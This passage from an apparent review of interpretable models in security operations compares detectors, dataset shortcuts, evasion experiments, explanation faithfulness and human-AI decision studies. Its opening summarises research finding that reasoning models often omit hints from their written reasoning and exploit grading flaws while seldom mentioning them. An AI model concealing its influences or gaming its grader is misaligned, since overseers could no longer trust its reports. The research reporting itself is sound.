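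Researchers can test whether a language model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favored one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25% of cases on average, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

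They also trained a model in six settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the settings it mentioned the flaw in less than 2% of cases.

These are early 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently. A model can also easily use a multiple-choice hint without writing anything down. When a model can solve a problem only by writing out intermediate steps, more of the real calculation has to be in the text. However, the test checks for only one known influence, so a model that mentions the hint may still leave out other things that affected its answer.

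An analyst can confirm from the records that the login's country and device are new. That shows the stated reasons are true, but the model might have recommended escalation because of something else in the alert, such as a note from a colleague who already suspected an attack.

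## Detecting malware, intrusions and phishing with interpretable models

Security teams often have the same event as both raw data and a table. When an employee opens a web page, computers exchange packets. A program such as CICFlowMeter turns the packets of each connection into one row, called a *flow*, with about 80 columns for features such as duration, number of packets and average packet length. Organizations store most processed network traffic in tables, according to *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

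Program files are bytes, but researchers can turn them into tables by extracting columns. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023) used a table of PDF files with 135 columns, including counts of fonts and pieces of JavaScript. Logs are sequences of events, and the order can matter more than any single event. Emails are text, and the detector in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) processes them with a small language model. But a link in an email can become a row in a table, with columns such as its length and the age of its domain. *Enhancing Phishing Detection through Feature Importance Analysis and Explainable AI* (Fajar, Yazid and Budi, 2024) lists nine public datasets of this kind.

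Rule lists and explainable boosting machines (EBMs) need these columns. Bhusal and colleagues write that complex neural networks often outperform simpler models on raw data such as system logs. Extracting columns can help black boxes too. *EMBER* (2018), which introduced a public dataset of features from Windows programs, reported that boosted trees trained on those features beat a recently published neural network that had learned its own features.

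### Signatures

SOCs use readable detectors every day. Suricata, a popular open-source program, compares network traffic with *signatures*, rules that people usually write by hand. Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), describe a rule that raises an alert if one address sends more than 50 connection requests within a second, a sign that someone is scanning the network for a way in. An analyst can read this rule quickly and look up the incident or threat report it was based on.

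Eriksson and Grov note that writing and maintaining signatures doesn't scale with the growing number and complexity of threats. Signatures also miss attacks that nobody has described yet.

Algorithms can also write rules. RIPPER, an algorithm from 1995, builds if-then rules from examples, removes conditions that don't help, and revises the rules to reduce errors on new cases. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) applies it to malware.

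### Comparisons on the same data

In *DeepWeave*, Saad, Bardhi and colleagues (2026) trained readable and black-box detectors on two datasets of simulated office traffic, using single packets from CIC-IDS2018 and flows from CIC-IDS2017. The results below are for 5,000 labeled examples of each attack type. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags.

| Detector | Packets: macro F1 | Packets: false alarms | Flows: macro F1 | Flows: false alarms |
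|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.881 | 2.6% | 0.726 | 5.3% |
| Learned rules | 0.857 | 0.7% | 0.603 | 12.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.499 | 36.6% | 0.508 | 22.1% |
| Random forest | 0.995 | 0.0% | 0.771 | 2.9% |
| Boosted trees | 0.943 | 0.1% | 0.825 | 2.7% |
| Neural network | 0.863 | 1.3% | 0.789 | 1.3% |
| DeepWeave (rules and neural network) | 0.985 | 0.0% | 0.919 | 0.8% |

The best readable detector, the decision tree, scored well below the best ordinary black box, by 0.11 on packets and 0.10 on flows, though it beat the neural network on packets. Suricata did much worse on packets. With a standard set of signatures, it flagged 28% of harmless cases, and adding signatures for the dataset's documented attacks didn't reduce that.

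DeepWeave, the researchers' own system, combines learned rules with a neural network and did best on flows. An analyst can see which rules supported an alert, but not how the neural network contributed. DeepWeave's lead was largest with only 50 examples per attack. However, the researchers had derived its rules from a larger pool of past data, so the comparison with models trained on only those examples wasn't entirely fair.

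*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) got a much better result from rules alone. The system learns rules that describe normal traffic to each server. For example, a rule might require a mean packet length of 430 to 610 bytes and 9 to 22 packets from the client. The system flags any flow that fits none of the server's rules. On CIC-IDS2017, its F1 was 99.65%, compared with 99.63% for the better of two black boxes trained on labeled attacks. On five other datasets, it led by 0.9 to 2.4 points. The rules also ran inside Suricata, where F1 was 0.7 to 2.1 points lower than in the offline tests.

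But IDSForge needed 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS2017. Each rule is short, and an alert comes with the nearest rule and the conditions the flow violated, so an analyst can easily see what was unusual. Lipton's test, however, requires that a person be able to step through the whole model, and nobody could do that with this many rules. Rules seem able to match black boxes on this data if there are enough of them, but a model small enough to read in full may do much worse.

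The gaps look smaller for phishing links. *Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?* (2024) compared eight methods on two datasets. XGBoost was the most accurate, at 97.1% and 99%, followed by a random forest at 97% and 98.6%. An EBM came next, then a single decision tree, and both beat another version of boosted trees.

There is less evidence on malware. Connors and Sarkar (2022), in *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files*, tested several methods on the EMBER features. Their neural network did best, followed by LightGBM and then a random forest, which was 1.67% behind LightGBM. A linear model, apparently logistic regression, scored lower still, at 87.37%. This fits the earlier argument that files have less label noise than logins, so a complex model can improve more on a simple one. But other interpretable models, such as an EBM or an optimal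 tree, might have done better than the linear model.

### What a small difference in accuracy can hide

Suppose a SOC monitors 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks. Detectors A and B each catch 90 of them, but A flags 0.1% of harmless events and B flags 0.5%.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| False alarms per day | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real attacks | 8.3% | 1.8% |
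| Work per day, at five minutes per alert | 91 hours | 424 hours |

Here, a difference of 0.4 points in accuracy means 333 more hours of work every day, although it would count as a tie in many comparisons.

Attacks have a low *base rate*, meaning they make up a small share of all events. Harmless events outnumber attacks by 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on them can produce far more alerts than the attacks do. A detector that catches 90% of attacks could flag no more than 0.009% of harmless events if at least half of its alerts are to be real.

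Test sets often have a much higher base rate. Phishing links make up 20% to 50% of the cases in the nine datasets that Fajar and colleagues list, and half of the flows in the main comparison by Fu and colleagues were attacks. Their rules flagged 0.34% of harmless flows on CIC-IDS2017. In the SOC above, that rate would produce about 3,400 false alarms a day. F1, which combines the share of alerts that are real with the share of attacks caught, would fall from 99.65% to about 5.5%. It would fall just as much for black boxes with similar error rates, so this doesn't reverse the comparison. But a high F1 on a balanced test is a poor guide to the workload.

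Detectors with similar F1 scores can also differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise. On the flows in Saad and colleagues' comparison, the decision tree scored only 0.045 lower in F1 than the random forest, but it flagged 5.3% of harmless flows while the forest flagged 2.9%. That difference would produce 24,000 extra alerts per million harmless flows. A fairer test for a SOC would limit each detector to the number of alerts analysts can investigate and count how many attacks it catches.

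### Datasets that make detection look easy

A readable model can also match a black box because the test is too easy. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, found that several published detectors had learned quirks of their datasets. They used Trustee, a program that produces a post-hoc explanation by training a readable decision tree to copy a black box's outputs. Trustee repeats this on different samples, picks the tree that agrees best with the others, and can prune it to the few branches that cover the most cases.

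One of the black boxes was a neural network that used the first 784 bytes of a connection to classify whether it went through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel. Its precision and recall were at least 99.9% in the original paper. Jacobs and colleagues extracted a tree with only three splits that reproduced all its test decisions. The first split used byte 49. The recordings without a VPN all included an extra header, while about 90% of those with a VPN lacked it, so byte 49 usually meant something different in each group, and the network had learned to recognize the file format. When the researchers randomly altered the first 128 bytes, the network did about as well as random guessing.

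Jacobs and colleagues found similar problems in CIC-IDS2017, the dataset behind several of the comparisons above. One of its attacks is Heartbleed, which tricks a server into sending back data from its memory. A random forest detected it perfectly, and the extracted tree showed that the size of the server's largest packet was enough to identify the attack. Without that column, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the recorded attacks had all left their connections open, making this total unusually large. They then ran 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after stealing data, and the forest missed every one.

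A third model, which used 4,480 bits from each flow's packets, had an F1 of 0.999 on the same dataset. Its tree relied on *time to live*, a number in each packet that starts at 64 on one common operating system and 128 on another. The attackers' computers were outside the network and the ordinary users' were inside, so this number largely distinguished the two groups. On traffic from a university campus, the model's average F1 was 0.282, and it missed all 1,344 denial-of-service flows (attempts to overload a server). The researchers had labeled the campus traffic with Suricata's alerts, so these labels were imperfect too, but their errors can hardly explain such a large drop in F1.

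Other researchers have found more problems in CIC-IDS2017 and similar datasets:

- *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, wrongly built flows, inconsistent timestamps and labeling problems in CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor. Other researchers have since released repaired versions.
- *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) describes errors in CICFlowMeter that came from a misunderstanding of TCP, the protocol that manages connections. Other datasets built with the tool may have the same flaws.
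- *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) counts only 11 distinct Heartbleed flows in CIC-IDS2017 after cleaning, and leaves them out of its experiments.
- In another dataset, CIDDS-001, one of the labels marks all traffic from an external server's two web ports as "unknown" or "suspicious", whether or not it belongs to an attack. *Machine Learning for Network-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) reports scores of nearly 100% on this label and treats them as a sign of overfitting.

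Wrong labels can also prevent complex models from outperforming interpretable ones. In *SoK*, Huang and Yang (2026) audited 14 benchmarks for classifying encrypted traffic, a neighboring field. The creators of some benchmarks had given every connection in a recording the same label, including unrelated connections, so connections that look identical can have different labels. On the public benchmarks with this problem, the highest balanced accuracy any model can reach using the researchers' chosen features is 0.56 to 0.76, however complex the model is.

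These flaws weaken the evidence both for and against the claim that interpretable models are less accurate. If one column in a dataset reveals the label, a tiny decision tree and a huge neural network will both score about 99%, and their equal scores are not evidence of how they would perform on real attacks. This problem can be hard to spot. For example, the detector in *Detecting new obfuscated malware variants* (2024) was trained on only one subtype of malware but recognized 14 others with an accuracy above 99.8%. It may have learned something that all malware shares, or it may have relied on an irrelevant difference between the malware and the harmless samples.

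Interpretability exposed the flaws that Jacobs and colleagues found. The detectors' scores did not reveal a problem, but a tree with three splits showed an expert where to look. The same approach can also help fix a dataset. In *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), researchers extracted trees, found that their models relied on time to live as a shortcut, collected better data and tried again. The next trees revealed another shortcut, and the models appeared free of shortcuts only after a further round. Scores from LIME and SHAP were consistent with the first shortcut but weren't enough to confirm it.

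However, the people reading these trees were researchers with time to inspect packets and run new attacks, not analysts with a few minutes per alert. Jacobs and colleagues think network data is so complex that replacing black boxes with readable models is generally impractical, and they use trees to check black boxes instead. Rudin would probably reply that a detector built as a small tree would have revealed the same shortcuts without a separate extraction step.

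### Whether a readable detector is easier to evade

Intruders can adapt to a rule once they know it. For example, an attacker who reads the signature for network scans can send 40 requests per second instead of 60 to stay below its limit. A readable detector might therefore stop working once someone outside the SOC sees it.

Black boxes are also easy to evade. In *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection*, Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024) trained an EBM, a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM on 24 timing columns from CIC-IDS2017. All four had an F1 above 89%. The researchers then slightly changed each attack's values in these columns, up to 15 times, until the model classified it as harmless. F1 fell below 0.1% for every model.

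The researchers also retrained the models with an altered copy of each attack in the training data. The EBM then detected about 60% of the disguised attacks, while each of the three black boxes detected more than 73%. This is some evidence that the EBM is easier to evade. But its readability can't be the reason, because the researchers' method used only the models' outputs and information about the columns, not the EBM's curves.

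Saad and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their simulated attackers could delay packets, pad them or send up to 20% more. About 23% of attacks got past a detector made only of rules, compared with 31% for the neural network. The rules' F1 fell from 0.803 to 0.761, while the neural network's ended at 0.478. According to the researchers, the rules held up better because they check features these attackers couldn't change, such as ports and protocol flags. A rule that depends on timing would be much easier to get around.

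The type of model also affects which attacks can be used against it. Some attacks on neural networks calculate which small change to the input would lower the score fastest. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* points out that these attacks don't work on tree-based models, whose output doesn't change smoothly with the input, so attackers have to use other methods.

A SOC can also read its own rules without publishing them. Secrecy helps less if attackers can buy the same product and test it privately, but they could probe a black box the same way. Readable rules are quicker to repair, since an operator can tighten or disable one IDSForge rule and reload the list without retraining the model. Fu and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much an attacker must change a flagged flow to evade the rules. A defender could use this limit to find weak spots, though an attacker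 with a copy of the rules could calculate it too.

None of these experiments let an attacker see the detector's rules or curves and plan around them. Fu and colleagues leave studying attackers who probe or imitate their rules to future work. The objection therefore remains plausible, but the results so far don't show that black boxes are safer.

### When an explanation is slightly wrong

Another objection is that post-hoc explanations can misrepresent the detector. In a SOC with a million events a day, an explanation that matches the detector 95% of the time would be wrong about 50,000 events, 500 times the number of attacks in the example above. If the mismatches fall on the rare attacks, analysts will get wrong explanations for the events they most need to understand.

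Fu and colleagues measured how often explanation methods failed to match a neural network that flags unusual traffic. The best of four methods mismatched the network on 5% to 7% of flows. Trustee mismatched it on 40% to 53%, whereas in the work of Jacobs and colleagues its trees almost always matched the black box. The two studies used different black boxes, and Fu and colleagues are a competing team, so it is hard to say how reliable Trustee usually is.

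The tree for the VPN detector reproduced every test decision but still gave a misleading picture of how the network worked. It implied that changing three particular bytes would make the network misclassify all the VPN traffic. When Jacobs and colleagues changed those bytes, accuracy stayed the same, because the network could still recognize the file format from other bytes. The tree had revealed a real problem but missed the network's ability to use those other bytes.

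Explanation methods can also contradict one another about a single alert. Bhusal and colleagues applied seven of them to a suspicious sequence of ten log events. Three methods gave the first event the highest score, while others scored it as evidence that the sequence was normal. Bhusal and colleagues also warn that attackers can manipulate explanations or use them to help reconstruct the detector.

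The usual response is to use a detector that needs no separate explanation. IDSForge makes its decisions with the same rules that the analyst reads, so the explanation can't differ from how the detector decides. Saad and colleagues tested how much DeepWeave's explanations mattered to its predictions. When they removed the most important part of the explanation, the probability of the predicted class fell to 0.13 on average. Removing SHAP's top feature left the neural network's probability at 0.91. The comparison somewhat favors DeepWeave because its explanations contained only two or three items, so each one mattered more than each of the about 16 items in SHAP's.

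A model's explanation can be exact even when its reason for a decision is bad. A rule that flags packets by their time to live is fully transparent, but it would be useless on a network where attackers and employees use the same operating system. The analyst has to know enough about networks to notice this flaw. In the sample alert that Eriksson and Grov built from another public dataset, the feature with the second-highest SHAP score was a time to live of 254, which may well be the same kind of shortcut.

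## Do explanations improve a person's decisions? Theory and pooled experiments

The comparisons in the last few sections scored models on their own. In a SOC, though, an analyst usually makes the final decision and may know things the model doesn't, such as that an employee is at a conference abroad. In *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018) therefore argue for measuring the accuracy of the person and the model together. They also prove a theorem that favors interpretable models on this measure.

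### A theorem about the pair

In Varshney and colleagues' set-up, a model and a person each have different evidence about the same event. The model calculates how much more probable its evidence is if the event is an attack than if it is harmless, then sends the person one of k signals instead of the number itself. In this set-up, a black box has k = 2 and outputs only "attack" or "clear". An interpretable model has k > 2, because a person who can read it can tell strong cases from weak ones, for example by seeing which branch of a decision tree a login falls into. The person then combines the signal with their own evidence in the best possible way. According to the theorem, the pair makes fewer errors when k > 2 than when k = 2.

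Suppose attacks and benign events are equally common, and a model sends three signals with these probabilities:

| Signal | If the event is an attack | If it is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Unsure | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attack | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The person's own judgment is right 70% of the time, so it favors one answer by 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. The model's "attack" signal is stronger evidence because it is six times as likely for an attack as for a benign event. The person should therefore follow the model when it is decisive and use their own judgment when the model is unsure. The pair is then right with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81, where 0.6 is the probability that the model is decisive and right, and 0.3 is the probability that it is unsure.

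If "unsure" is merged into "attack", the model has only two signals. "Attack" then appears for 90% of attacks and 40% of benign events, which favors an attack by 2.25 to 1, slightly less than the person's own judgment does. The person does best by accepting "clear" and otherwise relying on their own judgment. The pair is then right on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of attacks and on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of benign events, or 75.5% on average. The model alone is right 75% of the time in both versions, so a benchmark of the model would not show the pair's 5.5-point loss.

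The proof compares how much the signals for the two kinds of event overlap. If signal j has probability pⱼ for attacks and qⱼ for benign events, the overlap is

Σ pⱼ^(1−λ) qⱼ^λ

for the λ between 0 and 1 that makes the sum smallest. At λ = 1/2, each signal contributes √(pⱼqⱼ). In the example, "unsure" and "attack" contribute √(0.3 × 0.3) + √(0.6 × 0.1) = 0.545. The merged signal contributes √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so merging increases the overlap. Varshney and colleagues use a general inequality to show that this happens whenever the merged signals differ in what they imply about the event. The person's own evidence is the same in both cases, so it doesn't change the comparison.

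Strictly, the overlap determines how fast errors disappear as independent evidence accumulates. The theorem is slightly too strong for a single decision. An extra signal can't hurt a person who combines evidence perfectly, but it may not help either. For example, splitting "attack" into "probable attack" and "certain attack" doesn't change the decision if the person would follow the model in both cases.

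### What the theorem leaves out

Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't distinguish an interpretable model from a black box with a confidence score. A score, such as the 0.80 for the night-time login, already gives the analyst one of far more than two possible signals. The theorem is a good argument for showing people more than a yes or no, but it doesn't show that adding reasons to a score helps.

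Varshney and colleagues also assume that the model's evidence and the person's are independent given the true answer. But an analyst who reads the same login record as the model will often find the same cases difficult. If the person in the example can only guess whenever the model is unsure, the pair is right 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 75% of the time, no more than the model alone. The researchers expect their conclusion to hold under some dependence but have not proved it.

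The assumption that people combine evidence perfectly is probably the least realistic. Suppose the person rightly follows their own judgment when the model's output is inconclusive, but also overrules half of the conclusive outputs they disagree with. The pair is then right 75.5% of the time, so overruling the model this often eliminates the entire benefit of the third signal.

Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited data. The researchers note that, in this case, it is as if black boxes and interpretable models were equally accurate. Because the theorem assumes equal accuracy, it doesn't show what to do when the interpretable model is less accurate.

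### Whether accuracy should come first

Some writers think medicine should use the more accurate model even when it is harder to interpret. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes Alex John London's 2019 warning that, without assurance of offsetting benefits, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". For example, if a black box misses 5 of 100 tumors and a readable model misses 8, choosing the readable model means missing three more tumors. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works. Patients may agree with him. In a citizens' jury study that the paper cites, participants were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

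Hatherley and colleagues reply that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors have to interpret its output and act on it. People sometimes reject an algorithm even after seeing it perform well, and research suggests that they do so more when they find it opaque. The importance of accuracy also depends on the job. One pathologist in a study they cite wanted the AI only to point out suspicious areas, and said it didn't have to be very accurate because a person would look at those areas anyway. Citing Rudin, Hatherley and colleagues add that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may not exist.

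The example with three signals shows how both sides could be right. The readable model is 75% accurate alone, and an ideal person paired with it reaches 81%. Suppose the alternative is a black box that gives only two signals and is equally accurate on attacks and benign events. If the black box is more than 70% accurate, the ideal person should always follow it, so the pair is only as accurate as the black box. The readable model is therefore the better choice if the black box is 80% accurate, but not if it is 82% accurate. If the black box also shows a confidence score, it might be the better choice even at 80%.

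London asks for evidence that the benefits of interpretability outweigh the lost accuracy, and this seems fair. Hatherley and colleagues show that such benefits are possible, but their size depends on what people do with explanations.

### What explanations add on average

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. To combine experiments that score people in different ways, researchers often use the *standardized mean difference*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. For example, if accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and one group averages 70% and the other 75%, the standardized mean difference is 0.5.

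Haag, whose 2026 meta-analysis came up earlier, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In all of them, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, and different participants received different kinds of help. The results in standard deviations were:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI without explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
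| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, explained AI would improve accuracy by about 5 points over no help, but by less than 1 point over the prediction alone. If scores also followed a bell curve, a random person with explained AI would score higher than a random person without help about 64% of the time, and higher than one with only the prediction about 52 or 53% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction.

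Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias based on problems such as unclear assignment to groups or the exclusion of many participants after the fact. The added effect of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. In the comparison with no help, however, the effect was larger in studies with a low risk of bias than in those with some concerns.

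When Haag removed the five most unusual results, the remaining ones largely agreed with each other, and the average hardly changed, at 0.10. So large benefits in some tasks probably aren't cancelling out harm in others to produce an average near zero. Large effects are still possible in individual cases, as the Siemens factory experiment suggests. The differences between three types of explanation were not significant. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe a small change to the case that would reverse the prediction.

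The data are limited evidence about interpretable models for two reasons. Some of the AI-only groups saw a confidence score, which by Varshney's theorem already supplies much of what an ideal decision-maker would need, so the explanations could add less. Most of the explanations were also post-hoc, so a readable model might do better than these results suggest, though the apartment experiments gave little sign of this. Haag also left out experiments that showed explanations only after a decision, to teach people.

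### When the pair does worse than the model alone

A person who combined evidence perfectly would do at least as well with a model as the better of the two does alone, because they could ignore the weaker source. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether real pairs meet this standard by pooling 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) reported a new analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

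| The pair compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but on average the better of the two at the task would have done better alone than they did together. The second row for 2026 is based on only 54 experiments, because most studies of generative AI don't report how the AI does alone. The size of the loss also varies over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2022 and 2023 experiments in the first analysis showed no overall effect.

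AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. An AI model from another company checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full texts, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

In the 2024 analysis, how well a person and an AI did together depended mainly on which was better at the task alone. When the person was better, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments tested both situations with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also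 good at judging when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

If this holds in security, an analyst's review should improve a detector's decisions most where the analyst is already the better judge. A SOC may still have reason to keep analysts where the detector is more accurate, because a missed intrusion is a rare but very damaging error. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth including if they prevent such errors, which barely affect average accuracy.

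The two analyses disagree somewhat about explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores had a significant effect on how well the person and AI did together. In the 2026 analysis, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used better models or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory and didn't correct for the number of factors they tested. Haag's comparison is more direct because it uses AI-only controls from the same studies.

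### Over-reliance

Pairs do worse than they could partly because of *over-reliance*, accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure it as the share of wrong predictions that people accept. The opposite error, rejecting a correct prediction, is under-reliance.

An explanation can make people more accurate without helping them notice the model's errors. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions, and people accept 85% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. They get 68 + 10 = 78 questions right. If an explanation only makes the model more convincing, raising both rates by 10 points, they get 76 + 8 = 84 right. Their accuracy improves by 6 points, but they accept 12 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 10.

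This kind of gain turns into a loss when the model is usually wrong, as it is on the alerts that reach many analysts. Detector A in the previous section raised about 1,000 false alarms and 90 real ones a day. If explanations made analysts escalate 10 percentage points more of both, the analysts would catch 9 more attacks a day and escalate about 100 more harmless events. That might be worthwhile because missed intrusions are expensive, but the SOC could get the same result by telling analysts to escalate more often.

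Several recent experiments found this pattern or a worse one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction were already fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Explanations written by a language model made participants follow the AI more, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, and their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Fewer participants beat the AI's accuracy when they saw the persuasive explanations.

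In an experiment on hiring, the explanations contained clues to the algorithm's errors. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of the algorithm's scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected each score. For one of the underrated applicants, the chart showed that final grade and English skills had lowered the score, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Yet people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. People who saw them also felt that they understood the system better.

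*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. In the study, 200 people judged whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI manipulated to make some clear errors. Half of them also saw SHAP values. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this had two opposing effects. Directly, people who found the AI more transparent less often gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice. But they also considered the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs went along with following wrong advice more often. The researchers measured these beliefs with a questionnaire after the task, so the beliefs may not have caused the behavior.

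### Explanations that people can check

Vasconcelos and colleagues did find conditions under which explanations reduce over-reliance. They start from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of accepting it. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people won't check it. For example, someone estimating the calories in a meal from a photo gains little from an AI's estimate for each ingredient, because checking every estimate is as hard as judging the whole meal.

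To test this, the researchers asked people to find the true exit of a maze from four options, with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so following it with the eye was enough to expose the error. The first of their five studies had 340 participants and three sizes of maze:

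- On small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the path made no difference to over-reliance, as the researchers had predicted. People could easily solve these mazes themselves.
- On mazes of 25 by 25, they had predicted that the path would help, but again found no difference.
- On mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

In the later studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and also fell when people earned more for correct answers. This suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to spend. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that pushed people to think, for instance by making them wait before they saw an explanation. People accepted fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones.

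Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more broadly that explanations help people decide only to the extent that people can use them to check the AI's answer. They sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed such a check. In the five tasks where it did, including the mazes and some kinds of trivia question, the person and the AI together always did better than either alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

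The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were published, and explanations allow checking to varying degrees. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows people the prediction first and the explanation later to separate their effects. It similarly concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task.

Fok and Weld's view, if correct, weakens one of the main arguments for interpretable models, Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations can misrepresent the black box. They think such errors hardly matter for individual decisions, since even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't show whether the model's answer is correct. They accept that faithful explanations may help find faults in a model, as when researchers used decision trees to expose the flawed intrusion datasets.

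A feature attribution of 0.45 for "new country" is hard to use as a check on the night-time login. The analyst can confirm that the country is new, but it would also be new for any employee on a first trip abroad. It would probably help more to point to a record showing that the employee's badge opened an office door ten minutes before the login, because the analyst can look this up and it is strong evidence that someone else used the account. The analyst could conclude much less from the absence of such a record. Fok and Weld note a similar asymmetry in mazes, where a suggested route that goes through a wall must be wrong, but there may still be another way out.

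## Experiments with fraud and security decisions

Fraud review at an online store is much like alert triage. A model scores each payment, and people review the uncertain cases, with about a minute for each. Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts tested whether explaining the score helps. Both included a control in which the analysts saw the score without an explanation, which separates the effect of the explanation from that of the score.

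### A first experiment with fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) used a retailer's working fraud model, a kind of random forest, and real payments from November 2019. Six of the seven researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

The analysts went through three stages. At first they saw only the details of each payment, such as the shipping address, the billing email and the time since the last transaction. Then they also saw the model's score. Finally, they saw the score and the six features that had affected it most, each colored red if it pushed the score toward fraud and green if it pushed the score away. The features came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which follows a payment down each tree of the forest and adds up how much each feature changes the prediction along the way.

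| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good payments declined | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 60 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 45 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 46 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43 s |

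The score made the analysts 25% faster, but their accuracy fell to 51%. Random guessing would have done about as well, because half of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent. Explanations seemed to recover much of the loss, since accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with them than with the score alone. Jesus and colleagues list this improvement among their main conclusions, but they also report that it was not statistically significant. With only 200 payments in one condition and 300 in the other, a gap of up to about 9 points could be due to chance.

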